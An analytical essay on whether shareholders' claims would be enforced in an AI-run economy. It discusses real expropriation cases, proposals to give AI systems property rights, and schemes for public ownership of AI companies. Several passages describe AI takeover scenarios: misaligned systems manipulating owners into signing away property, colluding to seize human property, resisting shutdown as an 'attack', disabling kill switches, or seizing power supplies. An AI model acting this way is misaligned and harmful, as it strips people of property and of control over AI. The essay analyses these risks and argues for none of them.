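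Records of share ownership don't always agree. Shareholders sued over the 2013 buyout of the fruit company Dole and won a settlement covering about 37 million shares. People then submitted apparently valid claims for about 49 million. Short sales and unsettled trades had left several people with a claim to the same share, and the court left the brokers to resolve the competing claims.

If a company declares a dividend and then refuses to pay it, a shareholder can sue. If the company ignores the judgment, the court can order its bank to hand over the money. If directors lose an election and refuse to leave, a Delaware court can declare who the rightful directors are and punish anyone who defies its ruling. Each of these steps depends on someone, such as a bank clerk or a police officer, obeying the court. A human chief executive obeys partly out of fear of prison, which an AI chief executive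 may not have, so the court would need help from whoever could cut off the AI's money, electricity or computers. If AI systems also ran the bank and the power station, enforcement would depend on those systems obeying the court too.

### Owners on paper in Russia and China

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it barred many foreign investors from selling their Russian shares. The companies kept operating and some paid large dividends, but dividends owed to investors from countries that Russia called "unfriendly" went into restricted Russian accounts. In March the index provider MSCI dropped Russian shares from its main indexes at a price of effectively zero, although the investors still owned as many shares as before.

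In July 2023 a Russian presidential decree put the brewer Baltika, which belonged to the Danish company Carlsberg, under the temporary management of a state agency. The agency had all of an owner's powers except the power to sell. Carlsberg kept title to the shares but lost all influence over the business. It sold Baltika in December 2024 to a company owned by two Baltika employees. By then Russia required most departing foreign owners to sell at a discount of at least 60 per cent and wanted a payment to the state of 35 per cent of the market value. A seller who bore both costs would keep at most $5 million from a business worth $100 million.

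Many Russian savers similarly lost access to foreign shares they held through Russia's central depository when the European Union imposed sanctions on it in June 2022.

Investors in many Chinese internet companies have a weaker legal claim. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of such businesses, so the founders set up a second company, usually in the Cayman Islands, and list it in New York. Its Chinese subsidiary signs contracts with the business in China, which the founders or other Chinese citizens legally own. The contracts pass the profits to the subsidiary and let it vote the owners' shares. Accountants call the business in China a variable interest entity. Someone who buys the New York shares owns part of the Cayman company but no part of the variable interest entity.

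These contracts can fail when the person in charge stops cooperating. In 2010 the Taiwan-based company GigaMedia dismissed the head of its online games business in Shanghai. He kept the official seals and registration papers, and GigaMedia lost control of the business. A year later Yahoo, which owned about 43 per cent of Alibaba, revealed that the payment service Alipay now belonged to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said China's licensing rules had made the transfer necessary. Yahoo and the other shareholders negotiated compensation but didn't get Alipay back.

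Such cases have been rare, and China has tolerated these structures since about 2000. Alibaba paid its shareholders a dividend of about $2.5 billion in early 2024. Carlsberg's title to Baltika was much better than the title Alibaba's foreign investors have to its licensed Chinese businesses, but it was nearly useless for over a year. China wanted foreign capital to keep coming, while Russia was already under heavy sanctions and had much less to lose by mistreating investors. Human shareholders in an AI-run economy would similarly depend on whether the people or systems with power gained anything by honouring their claims.

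### Why the powerful might ignore existing title

Sceptics find it odd to expect AI to change everything except who owns what, as some people do when they predict that today's shares in AI companies will become claims on entire galaxies. In his reply to Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality, Zvi Mowshowitz says the essay assumes that people survive, still own most of the capital, can invest sensibly even though machines far outthink them, and have secure property however much of it they own. He says the essay's conclusion follows from these assumptions by basic maths, but he sees little reason to accept them. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

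Patel has replied that the essay's argument applies only if owning capital still means something. That is a fair defence, since an argument about who would get rich under secure property doesn't have to prove that property will be secure. But a reader who wants to know whether to rely on her shares needs to know whether it will be.

Distance alone could make property rights hard to enforce, since a court order sent to the Andromeda galaxy at the speed of light would take about 2.5 million years to arrive. On Earth, the sceptics' case depends more on who has power.

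Sceptics expect a misaligned AI system to keep everything for itself rather than hand it to people who might later replace it. The system might not have to break the law, because it could persuade owners to sign their property away. Courts can cancel a contract if one side took unfair advantage of the other, but a judge might be no better than the owner at spotting how the system had done it.

A well-aligned system might not protect shareholders either. If it cared about everyone's interests, it would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. If it redistributed everything, a small shareholder would lose her shares but might live much better.

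A winning group of people could also ignore existing property rights, just as a chief executive whose AI systems were secretly loyal to him could ignore being fired.

One reply is that AI systems trained to follow rules like today's would respect property for as long as the law protects it. The politicians and executives overseeing the transition will mostly be rich people who like the present order, and they may have no time to design another one. This is a good reason to expect property rights to survive a fast transition with obedient AI, but shareholders could not rely on it if the training failed.

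### Why AI systems might want secure property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems allowed to own property would themselves need property rights to be secure. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He would give AI systems with stable goals the right to refuse work, earn wages and own things such as land and shares. Today's models wouldn't qualify. People could own anything except the AI systems and could live entirely off rents and dividends.

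Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, take all of it and share out about $3,000 per person. Alaska couldn't stop them by force. Assadi thinks the biggest reason they don't is that everyone else would worry about being next, and people who expect to lose what they build stop building. He points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government seized factories and grain and banned private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole decline.

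On this account, AI systems don't have to like people to respect their property. Hunter-gatherers had very little private property, and some groups killed skilled hunters who refused to share. Assadi concludes that secure property comes from the need to coordinate a large society, not from human nature. Even an AI system that wanted only paperclips could work, save and buy paperclips, and it would lose its savings if nobody respected property.

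Assadi adds that developers would have a new reason to work on alignment, because a system that owned its wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to. In the 2026 podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that a developer who could train a system to hand over its wages could presumably train it to do whatever else the developer wanted, so people would hardly need the scheme to keep them safe. Assadi answered that later generations of AI might drift from the values of the first ones, and that property rights would protect people when alignment no longer did.

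Human owners would have to give up part of the surplus for this protection. One argument that they would stay in charge assumes that AI systems can't own property, so the surplus has to go to people. Assadi would let the systems keep some of it, and he expects them to control most of the world's property eventually, whatever people do. If he is right, shareholders would stay rich but own a shrinking part of the economy.

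### A game between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to reach a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Their model has two players, people and AI systems, with different goals. Each player can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining the AI systems counts as an attack by people.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
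|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI systems are peaceful, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If the AI systems attack, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. People therefore do better by attacking in either case, and so do the AI systems. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

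People and AI systems can't secure peace by signing a treaty, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. People could promise never to delete an AI system, but they would be tempted to break the promise once keeping it became expensive. Salib and Goldstein instead propose many small contracts, which a court can enforce. An AI system might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time. The system would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, as well as the right to own property, since people could otherwise take back the computing time.

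In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

Peace still isn't certain, because a player who expects an attack does better by attacking too. If all the trades together were worth 5,001 to each side, a player would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other was peaceful before choosing to trade, but only about 17 per cent sure if they were worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein hope that giving AI systems legal rights would show them that people meant to trade.

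The players also have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value future gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each side valued every trade 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades would be worth only 3,000 in total, so no number of trades could be worth more than a successful attack.

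A bigger problem for shareholders is that people must keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even after AI systems become better at everything. They compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and pays an accountant $300 to do her tax return, because doing it herself would take half an hour and lose her $500 of legal work. An AI system that was short of chips might pay people to look after its servers. But if it was short of energy, which people also use, it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

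A shareholder who lives off dividends doesn't offer anyone her work. She can sell her machines only once, and if she rents them out, AI systems could avoid paying rent by taking them. Assadi's argument is therefore more useful to her, because it doesn't require people to be productive.

### Taking only human property

AI systems might avoid the collapse that Assadi describes if they respected each other's property and took only humans' property. Mowshowitz expects them to coordinate on this at some point, because people have often done the same to groups that were rich but had little power.

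Assadi doubts that people and AI systems would naturally end up on opposite sides, since many organizations would contain both. He thinks that denying AI systems any rights would make that division more likely. In the interview he added that every AI system has to worry about becoming obsolete. If the most advanced systems took people's property on the grounds that people no longer do anything useful, older systems that still do simple jobs would realize that they too will be useless one day, and they would oppose the seizure.

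Filan asked about systems so advanced that they would never become obsolete. Assadi replied that weaker systems might go on strike or demand higher wages if they saw people lose everything. Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker systems might threaten to wreck their own data centres first. He also expected small, cheap models to remain better suited to repetitive work, so the stronger systems would gain little by destroying them.

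These replies work well against a rule that useless owners lose their property, but less well against a rule that humans lose theirs, because an obsolete AI system will never become human. One of Assadi's own examples illustrates the problem. In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokees out of Georgia, although the Cherokees had signed treaties and taken up modern farming. Assadi calls this irrational because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and fought harder. But settlers got the land, and white Americans didn't lose confidence in their own title deeds.

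In other cases the damage did spread. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent money to those merchants couldn't get it back, so they became wary of all Portuguese merchants. Russian courts later ordered the seizure of the car dealer Rolf and Moscow's Domodedovo airport, which Russian businessmen had built up. It is hard to say whether Russia's earlier seizures of foreign companies made this easier. The Inquisition kept seizing property despite the harm to trade, so the fear of wider damage discourages expropriation but doesn't always prevent it.

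A single seizure could also set off others. Filan imagined that each AI system had a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking the rule, and that once one did, the rest would have less reason to keep it. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one would break it is about 63 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought the systems might police each other.

### Amazon, the ice-cream seller and the conquistadors

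Very advanced AI systems might also treat people as people treat animals. Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants because nobody can explain a bargain to an ant, whereas people already understand property and contracts. He compares people to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure but is safe from Amazon. But the man has courts to protect him, and Amazon has little use for his ice-cream cart. AI systems that needed land or energy would have much more to gain from taking what people own.

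Sceptics point instead to the Aztecs, who were rich but badly armed and lost their gold to the Spanish. Assadi answers that even conquerors rarely take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because that made Mexico easier to govern, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. The clearest case of total expropriation he finds is Tasmania, where British settlers had far more advanced technology than the inhabitants and shared no legal system with them. He hopes that AI systems will develop gradually inside human property law, which would avoid such a sudden encounter. However, a shareholder in the same position as the Aztec royals would depend on remaining useful to the new rulers.

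Assadi accepts that his plan would fail against a single AI system that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else. Such a system wouldn't need anyone to work for it or trust it. Salib and Goldstein likewise limit their model to moderately powerful systems, and they wouldn't give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, because a sudden gain in power would change the payoffs.

Assadi puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are rough guesses that exclude milder losses. He expects wars and revolutions to continue in either case, and some owners to lose their property in them.

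## Proposals to widen or strengthen human ownership

Most proposals for sharing the wealth of an automated economy would give people money, but fewer would give them power over the companies that earn it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which here includes robots that can do manual work. The ranking leaves out how much money each scheme would hand out, so a citizen might get the same income from any of them but have different options if a company ignored her.

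| Proposal | What she gets | What she could do if a company ignored her |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the people who own the machines | Ask the donors to step in |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | Vote for politicians who would tax or regulate the company |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services from shares the state owns | Vote for politicians who would use the state's shares against the directors |
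| Universal basic capital | Shares of her own | Vote her shares, or sell them if the rules allow it |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of her own, with a device that can stop it | Switch it off |

### Gifts and basic income

Philanthropy could make everyone rich if the economy grew enough. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines a slightly generous investor who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1 per cent of them, enough for everyone alive to have about ten solar systems. But he isn't sure that generous people would behave the same way after such a huge change.

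Some AI companies and their owners have already promised gifts. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Those shares would be worth about $55 billion at the listing price. The fund might give money to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people, and Anthropic mentions workers hurt by AI as one concern. According to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, the board can add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline, which Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so a worker who got a payment one year couldn't insist on another the next.

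Philanthropy reduces the concentration of income, but nobody can enforce the payments. Trammell and Ho can imagine a stable arrangement in which rich owners cooperate only with others who give to the public, but a quarrel or a new deal among the rich could end it. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

A basic income gives citizens a legal claim, but it depends on the state's willingness to pay. Trammell and Ho describe a common argument that the state might not be willing. After the Industrial Revolution, employers needed workers who could read and lived close together in cities. Such workers could also organize strikes more easily if they had no political voice, which may partly explain why democracy and the welfare state spread. With robots doing the work, people would lose this leverage, and the state would lose much of its reason to keep paying.

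Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large, lasting payments to people whose work has little economic value, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Rich people also help enforce taxes on each other, since their own taxes pay for the courts that pursue tax cheats.

A basic income reduces the concentration of income, but its weakness is that recipients may be unable to enforce it. No country has yet supported its whole population after machines took over the work. Public support for the elderly is weaker evidence that such payments would last than it seems, because most elderly people used to work and most workers expect to grow old. Payments to people with lifelong disabilities are a better precedent, but a working majority still pays for them.

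### A public fund or private shares

A sovereign wealth fund lets the state act as a shareholder as well as a lawmaker. If a company moves abroad to escape a tax, the fund still receives dividends and can still vote its shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would create a fund of this kind. AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their stock, according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give every American just over $1,000. If AI shares crashed and the fund lost half its value, that payment would fall to about $500. Sanders says the public can't lose money in a crash, which is true in the sense that taxpayers wouldn't have bought the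 shares.

Owning half of a company might not give the fund half of the votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder holds 13 that carry ten votes each, while the rest carry one. If the company issues 100 new one-vote shares to the fund, the fund owns half the company but has only 32 per cent of the votes, while the founder has 41 per cent. The fund would need help from other shareholders to outvote her. At Anthropic, even that help wouldn't be enough unless the law also overrode the founders' special share.

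The bill would also give a lot of power to seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. They would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that hurt the public. A citizen who disagreed with them could only try to elect different politicians. The fund would spread ownership more widely but could concentrate control in the government, and the commissioners might understand an AI-run company no better than its directors do.

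The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites approvingly, caps its stake in any public company at 10 per cent, so it is a better precedent for sharing income than for public control.

Sam Altman has proposed a smaller fund. Six of the largest AI companies would each give the American government 5 per cent of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total. Hill and Menke object in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that the government would gradually use this fund up. If it sold a tenth of the original shares each year while their price rose by 10 per cent a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade and then own nothing. They want a permanent fund that spends only its returns. Such a fund would also keep its shareholder votes, which a government gives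 up when it sells.

Universal basic capital gives the shares directly to citizens. American children born between 2025 and 2028 are due to get investment accounts, known as Trump Accounts, with $1,000 from the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would like to put any government stakes in AI companies into these accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes similar accounts that would give adults shares in technology companies.

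When Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk advised the company to give the shares "directly to the public", according to Associated Press' *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026). The next day he promised one SpaceX share to every child in America, without explaining how. Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) puts the cost at about $10.8 billion for 72 million children, less than 2 per cent of Musk's wealth, and calls such promises a distraction from the lack of regulation. Musk could still outvote all the children combined.

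People could use a basic income to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that the state should give them capital instead of cash. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons for giving capital. People may save too little or invest badly because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone, including those who would rather have spent the money, from a few very rich people. And it may be cheaper for the state to invest on behalf of millions of small owners, especially if only large investors can buy into private companies.

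If citizens could sell their shares freely, many might do so, and ownership would become concentrated again. If they couldn't sell, they would keep their votes but have no way to exit. In either case, each citizen would have a tiny vote in a company she might not understand. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively could give citizens more real influence than millions of scattered shares. Basic capital mainly reduces the concentration of ownership. It does little to make companies legible to their owners, and courts would still have to enforce the citizens' claims.

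### A switch to stop the machines

Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal would give each citizen a piece of valuable equipment or a building, with a device that lets her redirect, shut down or destroy it. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be immensely risky. They use it to show how far control over capital could go.

The switch would let people withhold their machines as strikers withhold their work. If 1,000 citizens each owned one of a company's 1,000 machines, one owner could stop only a thousandth of its production, but 400 could stop 40 per cent. They would have to organize, and they would lose the income from their machines while the machines were off.

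An off switch is the most direct answer to non-enforcement, because it could work even if the courts and the police stopped helping. But owners would still be unsure when to use it. An owner who can't tell whether her company is draining a river might stop a harmless factory or leave a harmful one running. A criminal could also threaten to switch off something other people need, such as a power station.

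The protection would weaken if the company built new machines without switches. If it doubled its number of machines every year, the original owners could stop only an eighth of them after three years. Somebody would have to require a switch in every new machine and check that the company's AI systems hadn't disabled it.

### Investors from every country

Bostrom would rely on the ordinary stock market. In his "Open Global Investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. He calls this "basically the status quo", though an imperfect version of it. He compares it mainly with a US government project like the Manhattan Project, and with international projects.

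In his main example, a single American company issues three classes of shares. All three receive profits, but they carry one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone in the world might be able to buy the one-vote shares. The ten-vote and 1,000-vote shares could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with the 1,000-vote shares going to founders and other key parties. Foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent of the company for any one country.

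Shareholders would have some say over how the company develops AI and which products it sells. The American government could still block a dangerous product, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met government safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. A risky project would then need approval from both the company and the government, rather than from the government alone, as it would if the government ran the project.

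The proposal mainly addresses the risk that shareholders' rights would not be enforced. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a reason to oppose the United States seizing the company, because they would lose money. The company could also put data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises.

Bostrom adds a kill switch that works through cryptographic keys. Suppose nine countries each have a key, and the American data centres keep running only while at least four countries send regular signed messages. At least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the data centres. Ordinary shareholders wouldn't have keys, so an investor in Brazil would need her government to act for her and several others to join it.

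Commenters on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* doubted that foreigners would believe American promises. Bostrom replied that international investors still buy plenty of American assets. One commenter answered that he doesn't trust the country but buys them anyway because he can't afford to miss the gains.

Bostrom also argues that his model would be less unequal than nationalization. If all Americans owned an equal part of the project and nobody else owned anything, the worldwide Gini coefficient would be 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. He estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

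This comparison is a poor guide to control when some shares carry 1,000 votes. If all the other shares had one vote each, people whose 1,000-vote shares made up just over 0.1 per cent of the company could outvote everyone else. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely. But founders and early investors would have to agree to this, and they have the most to lose from it.

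Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, objected that the plan would legitimize giving these people extra influence over the future, even though he thinks they have made a catastrophe more likely. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. A 0.1 per cent stake cost $1 million then and about $1.1 billion at the listing price, so letting anyone in the world invest at that stage does little to help newcomers catch up. Another commenter wanted companies to dilute or redistribute the early holders' shares.

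Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against confiscating property from people who invested under the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 per cent on incomes above $1 trillion. But an income tax wouldn't by itself take votes away from shareholders, so his proposal could protect them against governments and still leave control concentrated among early holders.

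According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom intends the model to be temporary, until people can design something better for superintelligence. A commenter on the paper worried that by then the owners would be powerful enough to block any change.

### An AI representative for every owner

A personal AI representative might help a shareholder understand what her company is doing, which none of these schemes would do. It could do the work of an AI auditor and also negotiate on her behalf, which goes well beyond the AI voting tools that some fund managers use today.

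Jan Kulveit supports giving individuals AI representatives but thinks it wouldn't be enough. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, he argues that companies and governments would have better representatives because they could spend far more on computing. Today a person who sues a large company may face better lawyers, but she can sometimes outsmart them because they are still human. Kulveit expects a cheap AI model to lose to the best model a corporation can buy.

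How much this matters depends on how much a stronger AI system can gain from a weaker one in a negotiation, which Kulveit admits is unclear. His research group began testing this by having AI systems bargain with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. A weak representative might do well enough if it only had to check whether a dividend had arrived, but it would be at a much greater disadvantage judging a plan that the company's systems had designed to confuse it.

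Kulveit's other reason would apply even if everyone had equally good AI. A company can train its systems to share information and follow one strategy, but each shareholder's representative would serve a person with her own goals. If one shareholder wants to save a river, another wants higher dividends and a third wants faster growth, their representatives may fail to agree on a vote while the company carries on with its plan.

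A commenter replied that AI representatives could still coordinate much better than human negotiators if they shared some values. Agreement seems most likely on dividends, since almost every shareholder wants to be paid. Shareholders might find it easier to defend their income together than to agree on what the company should do.

Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. Another commenter had proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and that these representatives debate under fixed rules in a giant parliament. This would stop rich people from buying better representation, but the government would have to run the parliament honestly and make companies obey its decisions.
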